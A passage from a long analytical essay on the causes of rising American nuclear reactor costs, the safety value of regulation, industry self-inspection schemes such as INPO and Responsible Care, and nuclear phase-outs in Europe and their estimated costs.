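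Koomey and colleagues also think it misleading to include the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s. Many produced only tens of megawatts and were very expensive per kilowatt, so starting a series with them makes later costs look flatter. The same objection applies to *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), which found that costs in seven countries fell rapidly until the late 1960s or 1970s and then rose rapidly. The early fall is weak evidence of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor should have cost. The later rise, which began well before Three Mile Island, is harder to dismiss.

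### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to trace the increase to particular parts of a plant. They began with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per kilowatt rose to about 2.15 times its previous level, whereas costs usually fall as an industry gains experience.

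Frequent design changes do not fully explain the rise in costs. Four standard reactor designs each reached more than 8,000 megawatts of capacity in the United States, and costs rose within all four. For three of the designs, the first plant built was the cheapest. But plants of the same design still differed, because utilities could surround the same reactor with different buildings and equipment.

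Eash-Gates and colleagues used a government database that divided the cost of one typical Westinghouse plant into 61 items. They calculated each item's share of the rise in total cost from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the rise. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the physical plant and the labour of installing it.

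The 72% is the share of the increase classified as indirect costs, not the share caused by regulation. Pielke, who argues that the American cost increase was a policy choice, describes these indirect costs as including the reviews and equipment checks needed to meet changing requirements. But an engineer's salary counts as an indirect cost whether she is redesigning a pipe to satisfy the NRC or correcting a contractor's mistake. Extra concrete required by a safety rule counts as a direct cost and falls in the other 28%. The database's compilers wrote in 1988 that indirect costs had risen because of new rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, but they did not say how much each contributed.

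To examine the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building in detail. That cost depends on the amount and price of the steel and concrete, workers' wages, and how much material a worker installs in an hour. When several of these change at once, their effects multiply, so the researchers had to decide how to divide the total change in cost among them.

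They divided the cost increase among the factors behind it in proportion to the logarithm of the change in each factor. Suppose the cost of a steel shell triples from $100 to $300 because builders use twice as much steel and each tonne costs 1.5 times as much to buy and install. The logarithm of 2 is 63% of the logarithm of 3, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 37%. Using more steel therefore accounts for $126 of the $200 increase, and the higher cost per tonne accounts for $74.

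Between 1976 and 1987 the design of the containment stayed the same, but workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. Productivity in the construction industry as a whole fell by only about 14%. The decline in containment work was especially sharp between 1979 and 1980. From 1987 to 2017 the containment's cost rose mainly because of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, with a steel shell five times as thick. In an emergency, the new containment can cool itself by natural air circulation without any action by operators.

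Finally, the researchers used documents and engineering judgement to assign each change to a human cause. They attributed about 30% of the building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. They classified the AP1000's thicker shell as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. They classified part of the slowdown from the NRC's new paperwork and testing requirements the same way. The 30% estimate covers only direct interference, so safety rules may account for more of the increase.

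The 30% also applies only to the containment, whose direct costs made up just 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. For whole plants, Pielke cites a 2010 study by NRC staff of the rules that require builders to document and trace every weld, cable and component. The staff estimated that these rules added 15% to 25% to construction costs compared with a system that matched the checks to the risk. That is a large increase for one set of rules, but much smaller than the increase after Three Mile Island.

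### Why other countries built more cheaply

Pielke's main evidence that costs did not have to rise is that some countries with similar reactors kept them down. He uses the data collected by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly 11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | 1,300 to 2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200 to 5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
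| South Korea | About 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,690 (begun in 1997), then 1,762 to 2,061 (begun from 2008 to 2013) |

The Japanese row leaves out a few very expensive demonstration reactors from the 1960s. Japan's reactors took only about four years to build on average.

In *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that French reactor costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the first reactor to the last. Another version of the paper reports that builders learned from repeating the same size and type of reactor, and that costs rose because France moved to larger ones. Koomey and colleagues distrust the cost figures because the French state auditor left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including those costs would raise the total by 14%, but would make the increase over time steeper only if more of them belonged to the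 later plants.

South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern period, but its figures are the least reliable. They come from the state-owned utility, and no outsider has audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 within the 2016 article, so some of the costs may be estimates for unfinished plants. In 2012 a scandal over the certification of parts delayed several Korean reactors. The scandal suggests that some of Korea's quality checks had failed, and looser checking might explain part of its low costs.

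Even if the figures are right, the countries differed in more than their safety rules. One Korean company designs, builds, owns and operates all the country's reactors, and from 1984 it built the same standard design repeatedly. American utilities bought from four competing manufacturers. In China, costs fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest units, according to a study by Liu and colleagues that Pielke cites. The best predictor of a Chinese plant's cost was the share of its components made in China. Those components cost about half as much as imported ones. Most of these differences are policy choices in Pielke's sense, but only some concern safety.

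Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, used a cost model to separate the effect of rules from the effect of prices. She first compared two Korean designs, one adapted to European requirements. The European version needs a second containment and a "core catcher", a structure beneath the reactor that holds melted fuel. These additions explained a significant part of its higher cost per kilowatt, although its smaller size also raised that cost. She then compared plants of the same French design at Hinkley Point in England and Taishan in China, and found that most of the large difference in cost came from the prices of labour and materials.

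Comparing plants within one country avoids many of these problems. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) compares American nuclear and coal plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Nuclear plants cost more in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High wages or land prices in those states would have made both kinds of plant more expensive, so political opposition to nuclear power is a more likely explanation. This is still a correlation, and because it concerns differences between states, it does not show what caused the national trend.

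Safety rules, including the rework and delay they caused, were probably a major cause of the rise in American reactor costs, and quite possibly the largest, but the evidence does not support a precise share. The 1986 analysis's estimate of about half is only an informed guess, because it counts every steady change over time as regulation.

### Cheap gas and flat demand

transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names competition from natural gas and stagnant demand for electricity as two other explanations for nuclear power's decline. The post calls the three explanations "easy to list, hard to rank". Part of the difficulty is that they answer different questions. Flat demand and cheap gas do not make a reactor more expensive to build. They reduce what a utility is willing to pay for one.

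France offers a partial test, because it had strong government support for nuclear power and much smaller cost increases. Its reactors averaged only 61% of capacity in 1988, according to the post, and the country had little reason to build more. In the United States, companies revived their plans for new reactors in the 2000s and the NRC licensed 14, but they finished only two. Gas had become cheap by then, and demand for electricity stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. Physics Today lists both among the reasons the government projected in 2021 that American nuclear capacity would be lower in 2050 than in 2020.

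Pielke argues that regulation also helped gas outcompete nuclear power. New gas plants cost $722 per kilowatt in 2022, about a twentieth of the full cost of the recent reactors at Vogtle. He lists seven federal policies that help explain the difference. Much of the gap would remain without those policies, because a gas plant does not need to contain radioactive fuel or cool it after shutdown. Even South Korea's cheapest reactors cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as an American gas plant.

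He also overstates the cost of waiting for a licence. He calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, which is a year's interest at 7% on the full amount. But the owner has not yet borrowed most of that money during the review.

Some of Vogtle's problems also had little to do with how strict the rules were. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy blamed late deliveries, unfinished engineering when construction started, an inexperienced workforce, and components that failed between 40% and 80% of their tests. Strict documentation rules made each failure more expensive to correct. The workforce was inexperienced partly because of the earlier halt, when the country went some thirty years without starting a reactor. The second new unit was cheaper than the first.

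### What the rules bought

The cost of the rules has to be weighed against the safety they provided, which is harder to measure. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) linked longer licence reviews to fewer safety events, based on a count of the reports that the owners of 115 reactors filed with the NRC from 1984 to 2020. Owners must report unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment, releases of radiation above the limits and similar events.

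Operating licence reviews averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months, or 3.9 times as long, for applications made after it. If each 1% of extra review time comes with 0.4% fewer events, a review 3.9 times as long comes with 42% fewer events (3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58).

Some of Benson's other results count against the idea that the reviews caused the reduction. Longer reviews for construction permits, which come when a design is easiest to change, had no detectable link with later safety. Opposition from state governments had no detectable link with it either, although it was associated with longer licensing. Reactors that opened later, under stricter rules, did not have fewer events than older ones, though backfits to the older plants may explain this.

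Changes after the plants opened seem to have mattered much more. The typical reactor reported 97% fewer events in 2020 than in 1984. The most expensive rules were meant to prevent meltdowns, and American reactors have had too few serious accidents for anyone to calculate how many the rules prevented.

Nordhaus thinks the later rules added very little safety, because the accident at Three Mile Island did almost no harm to public health even though the plant had none of the equipment required afterwards. This is a reasonable argument against the rules of the 1980s but a poor one against earlier rules, since the containment building that kept the radiation in was itself a safety measure.

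### What the United States gave up

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates how much the United States loses each year because reactors are so expensive. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Heninger assumes that nuclear power could supply another 20% of this, or 800 million megawatt-hours, without major changes to the grid. If nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, the saving would be $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

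The $20 depends on what a reactor would cost under different rules. Heninger starts from a current cost of about $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up 80%, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much, which would reduce the $120 to $30. Adding back the other $30 gives a total of $60. He compares this with a range of estimates for coal and gas:

| Alternative | Cost per megawatt-hour | Saving per megawatt-hour with nuclear at $60 | Saving per year on 800 million megawatt-hours |
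|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $70 to $160 | $10 to $100 | $8 billion to $80 billion |
| Natural gas | $40 to $70 | −$20 to $10 | −$16 billion to $8 billion |

The $16 billion is therefore near the low end of the range for coal. The saving compared with gas is close to zero and could easily be a loss, and Heninger himself calls it marginal. Gas is the more realistic comparison for a plant built recently, because its share of American electricity rose from 24% to 40% between 2010 and 2022 while coal's fell from 45% to 20%. Coal is the better comparison for the reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s and 1980s.

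The estimate also assumes that different rules would bring American construction costs down to South Korea's. If the new rules closed only half of the gap, nuclear power would cost $105 per megawatt-hour, which is more than any of the estimates for gas and within the range for coal.

The cost of the rules has to be weighed against the cost of the accidents they prevent. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost $166 billion. If the rules cost the United States $16 billion a year, they would have to prevent an American accident of that size about once every ten years to pay for themselves. If the alternative to nuclear power is gas and the rules add almost nothing to the cost of electricity, preventing even one such accident in a century would justify them on these figures.

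Air pollution changes this result. Heninger uses estimates of 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Replacing 800 million megawatt-hours of coal power with nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year, and replacing the same amount of gas power would prevent about 2,000. He values the avoided climate damage at $30 billion a year for coal and $20 billion for gas. The climate benefit of replacing gas would alone exceed the extra cost of nuclear power, even at the highest estimate of $16 billion a year.

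## Industries that inspected themselves after an accident, from 1979

Reactor owners began to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although no law required it. The government was tightening its own rules on reactors at the same time. American chemical makers and offshore oil companies later set up schemes of their own after other disasters. Companies that joined committed to spending money on safety and, in the nuclear industry, to letting other utilities' engineers watch their staff at work, but they did not have to sell less.

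### Why one firm's accident hurts its rivals

A company often gains customers when a rival has an accident, but it may lose them if the public cannot tell the two apart. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Accidents caused much of the decline, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. Only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between companies.

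The title of *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, refers to the same predicament among reactor owners. Suppose 50 companies own one reactor each, every reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and the government would close them all after any such accident. The chance of closure is then about 4.9% a year. A company that made its own reactor perfectly safe would reduce this only to 4.8%, whereas a scheme that halved the risk at every reactor would reduce it to 2.5%. In the earlier two-firm example, a shared reputation raises *h*, the loss a firm attaches to each unit of hazard, whoever sells it.

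Each company would benefit most if all the others accepted inspection and it did not. King and Lenox describe two ways this temptation can ruin a voluntary scheme. Badly run firms may join to look respectable, and members may adopt the rules on paper without following them. Most industries never try such a scheme. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

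Reactor owners had also, as Devanney points out, in effect become one another's insurers. Congress had amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975 so that every owner would have to contribute to the damages after a large accident at any plant.

### How INPO inspects its members

The utilities founded INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 and have paid for it ever since. By the time of the 2010 Gulf oil spill, it was inspecting 66 sites run by 26 utilities, visiting each site about every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The same article gives five to six weeks as the length of an inspection. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes two weeks of observation at the plant by INPO staff and experienced people from other sites. The people from other sites know how operators behave at a well-run plant,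 and they take ideas back to their own.

INPO's inspectors look for excellence rather than compliance with the law. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO makes the final decision. The slides also highlight the role of chief executives, who sit on INPO's board and all attend its annual conference. INPO gives each plant an overall rating (in the 1980s, the worst was 5) and presents its findings to the chief executive in person. Executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor rating is embarrassing even though the public never sees it.

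INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. The main exception is for Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the utilities' plants and made it a condition of cover for at least one company that INPO send it every evaluation. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The NRC, which Rees (quoted by King and Lenox) called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backs the scheme with its power to close a plant.

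### Peach Bottom

INPO faced its hardest test at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owners ignored its advice for years. The president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, sent the NRC a long letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, setting out this history (Austin 1988).

INPO reported in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and told the company's two most senior executives. It returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and found the company's managers defensive when he met them. He tried again in private in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the chain reaction. That October the plant's rating improved from 5 to 4. The NRC was issuing similar warnings. It found sloppy work and complacency in its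 own assessment in June 1986, and its chairman met Everett privately in November.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw in the control room, and when nothing changed they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates their report to 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. It had found that control room staff had been sleeping or otherwise neglecting their duties for at least five months. People the company interviewed also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

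INPO gave the plant another 5 that September. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior managers rather than the operators who had lost their jobs, and asked the company to show his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned within a week, according to a chronology that the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled from press reports. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) records that by early March the company had chosen a new president and announced Everett's retirement.

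The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, its largest penalty until then, and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The NRC did not allow a restart until April 1989, and a company spokesman put the total cost of the shutdown at $300 million, much of it for replacement electricity. Pennsylvania's utility commission also ordered the company to cut its prices by $37 million a year until the plant could reopen. Shareholders therefore bore a good part of the loss, although the company later sought to recover $107 million from customers.

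INPO had identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown and failed to get it corrected. Pate's letter probably ended the careers of the two executives, but by then the company was losing money every month, and the letter was going to an insurer and a regulator whose approval the company needed. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, they have reversed the order of events, because Pate's letter reached the NRC ten months after the plant shut down.

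Confidentiality also meant that people living near Peach Bottom could not know that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating. In September 1988, after months of asking for information, the governor of Pennsylvania ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state gained access only through a settlement the following February.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

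In 2010, INPO's leaders told the commission on the Gulf spill that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Rees, an outside scholar, also judged self-regulation a surprising success. American reactors certainly improved. Reported safety events fell steeply after 1984, and government figures show that reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

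These trends do not show how much INPO contributed. The NRC imposed its own reforms over the same years, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with making nuclear power relatively safe. Owners were also modifying their plants and gaining experience. The strength of the NRC's contribution is also open to doubt, because *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, reported that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

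The rise in output helps to explain why members put up with the inspections. A reactor that breaks down less often is safer and more profitable, so much of what INPO asked for would have paid for itself. Self-inspection was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a reactor, so its success is weaker evidence that an industry will police itself when safety brings no financial return.

### Responsible Care

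The chemical industry had a larger gap between what protected the public and what was profitable. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main American trade association, launched a scheme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a persistent offender, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove,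 but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

King and Lenox tested the programme with figures that factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, since those are the reporting thresholds for the two chemicals. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

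Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. They also improved more slowly afterwards, as the rest of the industry began cutting its emissions faster after 1990 while members continued at roughly their old pace. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies on the few firms that joined late or left early. Membership did not speed up improvement in either analysis.

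Dirtier companies might have joined because they expected to have trouble cutting pollution and wanted help. Their slow progress would then be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining on behalf of all their plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring in its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership, and compare plants whose own circumstances were similar.

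Members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another in the same company, which may not always be true. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the draft, which used fewer plants, found no overall difference in most of its analyses and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution.

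The result for accidents was very different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still avoid an estimated $180 million in losses a year.

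Incentives may explain why members prevented accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, exposes the company to lawsuits and reminds the public of Bhopal. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and few outsiders can tell which company is responsible. King and Lenox observe that the industry was protecting its reputation rather than the air and water, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think.

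The association later addressed the most obvious weakness, the lack of outside checks. By 2002 it was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes and added outside verification, at least of plant security (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor. Andrew King suggested in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

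Later evidence does not support this hope. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less.

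### The Center for Offshore Safety

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. The presidential commission investigating the disaster asked whether oil companies could create a self-policing body like INPO to supplement government oversight (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

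The industry already wrote many of its own safety rules through the American Petroleum Institute (API), and the government often adopted them as regulations. But API was also the industry's chief lobbyist, and the commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, that lobbying had compromised API's work on safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. The government had no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement, and failed cement contributed to the blowout.

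API began developing a safety programme for deep water, although the commission doubted that a lobby group could run one credibly (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). In 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety. The centre borrowed INPO's idea of outside scrutiny and had independent auditors examine members' safety management systems, but it remained part of API and so lacked INPO's separation from lobbyists. Its audits also resemble the certification that made no measurable difference in the chemical industry.

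Oil companies would have found INPO hard to copy even with a separate organisation. Oil & Gas Journal notes that the offshore industry is more fragmented than the nuclear industry, its rigs move about, and there may be several sound ways to drill the same well. Companies also have trade secrets to protect and more reason to fear antitrust law. A drilling project involves several firms. BP, which owned the Deepwater Horizon well, had hired Transocean to supply the rig and Halliburton to cement the well, and the commission found serious mistakes by all three.

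Government rules may matter more to offshore safety than any industry club. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, Britain required operators to demonstrate that they could manage their risks. The American Petroleum Institute resisted a comparable American requirement for years, and the government imposed one only after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The comparison does not account for differences in the work or the weather, but the companies' general attitude to safety cannot easily explain the gap, because they behaved differently under different regulators.

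### Which of INPO's advantages mattered

INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered most. Responsible Care's introduction of certification is more informative because it changed only one feature. It added outside checks, but the association still had little power to punish its members, and results did not improve. Inspection alone also failed at Peach Bottom, where INPO's inspectors were competent and their findings were accurate, but the company's executives disregarded the findings until the NRC had closed the plant.

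The number of members probably mattered too. A few dozen chief executives can know one another and notice who is failing, and INPO covered every power reactor in the country. Responsible Care had 130 to 160 members in the 1990s, out of about 1,500 companies with chemical plants. Members owned only about a third of the plants, so most of the industry could benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without following the codes. A very large company, such as King and Lenox's example of DuPont, may accept this because it has a lot to lose from the industry's bad name.

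The nuclear utilities' lack of competition is the hardest of their advantages to judge. When they founded INPO, most were still monopolies that could pass costs on to customers, and they lost no customers by sharing what they knew. Chemical companies had neither protection. But nuclear operators kept cooperating after electricity markets opened to competition. Reliabilityweb describes an Exelon employee who spent a week advising operators at a plant owned by a competitor, Entergy, with his managers' full support. Competing firms can evidently maintain such an arrangement once it exists, at least while an accident at one plant still threatens the others. It is less certain that they would have created it while competing.

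## Countries that gave up nuclear power, and the reversals since 2022

After Three Mile Island, American utilities kept running their reactors and inspected them more closely. Austria, Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power, and Sweden voted to do so eventually. Voters and governments in these countries were open about wanting to avoid a hazard, so their motive is clearer than the motive for cancelling the American plants.

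### Austria, Sweden and Italy

Austria paid for a complete nuclear plant and never switched it on. Publicly owned utilities began building the 700-megawatt reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972. By 1978 it was nearly ready to run, but opposition had grown so strong that the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum. On 5 November, 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, a majority of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million. Some of them may have been voting against Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

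The owners maintained the Zwentendorf plant until 1985, hoping the ban would be lifted. By then it had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion. The owners were federal and provincial companies, so customers and taxpayers bore the loss. The utilities also built a coal-fired plant a few kilometres away. The ban has lasted 48 years. It removed the risk of a nuclear accident at the plant, but part of the replacement electricity came from coal, which has its own hazards.

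Sweden's referendum of March 1980 had much less effect. Voters chose among three proposals, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The strictest, which would have closed the six operating reactors within ten years, won 38.7%. The other two, which allowed the country to finish six more reactors and run all twelve for their working lives, won 58% between them. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, but Sweden went on to double its number of reactors, and ten were still running in 2010.

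The Swedish government forced only two reactors to close early, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. Both were at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, and the state compensated their owner, partly with shares in another nuclear plant. The politicians who set the phase-out deadline had put it thirty years away, so they faced almost none of its consequences. In 2010 their successors voted to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones.

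In November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted in referendums on nuclear subsidies and the choice of sites for plants. Closing existing plants was not on the ballot, but the government shut the country's last three reactors by 1990 and stopped work on a large new plant at Montalto di Castro. ENEL, the state monopoly that owned the plants, recovered its losses through a surcharge on electricity bills. Italy then imported more electricity, much of it from French reactors, so some of the hazard moved to France.

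In 2008 a new Italian government, which was promoting a programme to build reactors again, claimed that the phase-out had cost over €50 billion. Any such total depends on what Italian reactors would have cost to build and run, and on the price of the fuel that replaced them. Voters blocked the programme in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, with 94% against it. Construction had not begun, so Italy had little to write off this second time.

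### France

France never gave up nuclear power. It responded to the 1973 oil crisis by ordering reactors in large batches from a single manufacturer. The state-owned utility EDF built and ran them, and within two decades they produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Local protest led President Mitterrand to cancel a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, in 1981. In 2020 the government closed two working reactors at Fessenheim and agreed to pay EDF about €400 million initially, with further payments depending on electricity prices.

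The French avoided much of the air pollution that Germans endured, but they depended on reactors so similar that a fault in one could exist in many. In 2022 EDF found cracks in the pipes of several reactors and shut others to check them, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in over thirty years. Germany, which was then burning extra coal, exported electricity to France.

### Germany's phase-out and the utilities' compensation

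Germany twice decided to give up nuclear power. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a gradual exit with the utilities, and parliament made it law in 2002. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, the law gave each plant a quota of electricity to produce before it closed, and the last plant would close in the early 2020s. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government postponed the exit into the 2030s.

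The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011, and about 250,000 Germans joined protests over the next few weeks. Merkel suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline, and they permanently lost their licences that August. Their four owners, listed in World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, had until then run 17 reactors that supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. The other nine were to close by the end of 2022.

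The utilities sued. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out but required partial compensation. The companies could claim for electricity that the 2002 law had promised them the right to produce but that they could no longer produce in time, and for money they had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension. They could not claim for all the profit that the extension would have brought.

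In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay energy companies €2.4 billion. Its ministries said the agreement had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out", as quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout* lists about €1.42 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall received the most because both its plants had closed in 2011, so it had nowhere to use its remaining quota.

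Greentech Media reported that Vattenfall had claimed almost €4.7 billion in international arbitration, so its settlement was about 30% of its claim. RWE said that operators would receive €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could not produce. Taxpayers paid the compensation and shareholders absorbed the rest of the loss. The utilities also paid about €24 billion into a public fund for nuclear waste in 2017, but most of that waste would have needed storage even without the early closures.

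### How economists estimated the cost to everyone else

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimate the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the lower annual figure is more than the entire settlement with the utilities. Most of the social cost came from early deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

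A simple comparison of Germany before and after 2011 would not have shown this. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112.5 gigawatts. The researchers therefore had to estimate how much coal Germany would have burned if the reactors had stayed open.

Deschenes and two colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict each power plant's hourly output, using data from 2010 to 2019. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that the algorithm used electricity demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission grid. The researchers then predicted output with the closures and with the reactors still running, and attributed the difference to the phase-out.

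If Germans need 50 gigawatts beyond what wind and solar supply in a given hour, other plants have to provide all of it with the eight reactors closed. If the reactors had been running and supplying 8 gigawatts, the other plants would have provided only 42. If an old coal plant normally runs when the others must supply 50 gigawatts but stands idle at 42, its fuel costs and pollution in that hour are a result of the phase-out. The researchers added up these differences over every plant and every hour, including changes in imports, and put a money value on the deaths from the extra pollution.

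News reports often give a figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which comes from an earlier version of the work, as the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* shows. That version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% due to deaths. The published estimate is lower, so the figure of 1,100 deaths does not apply to it.

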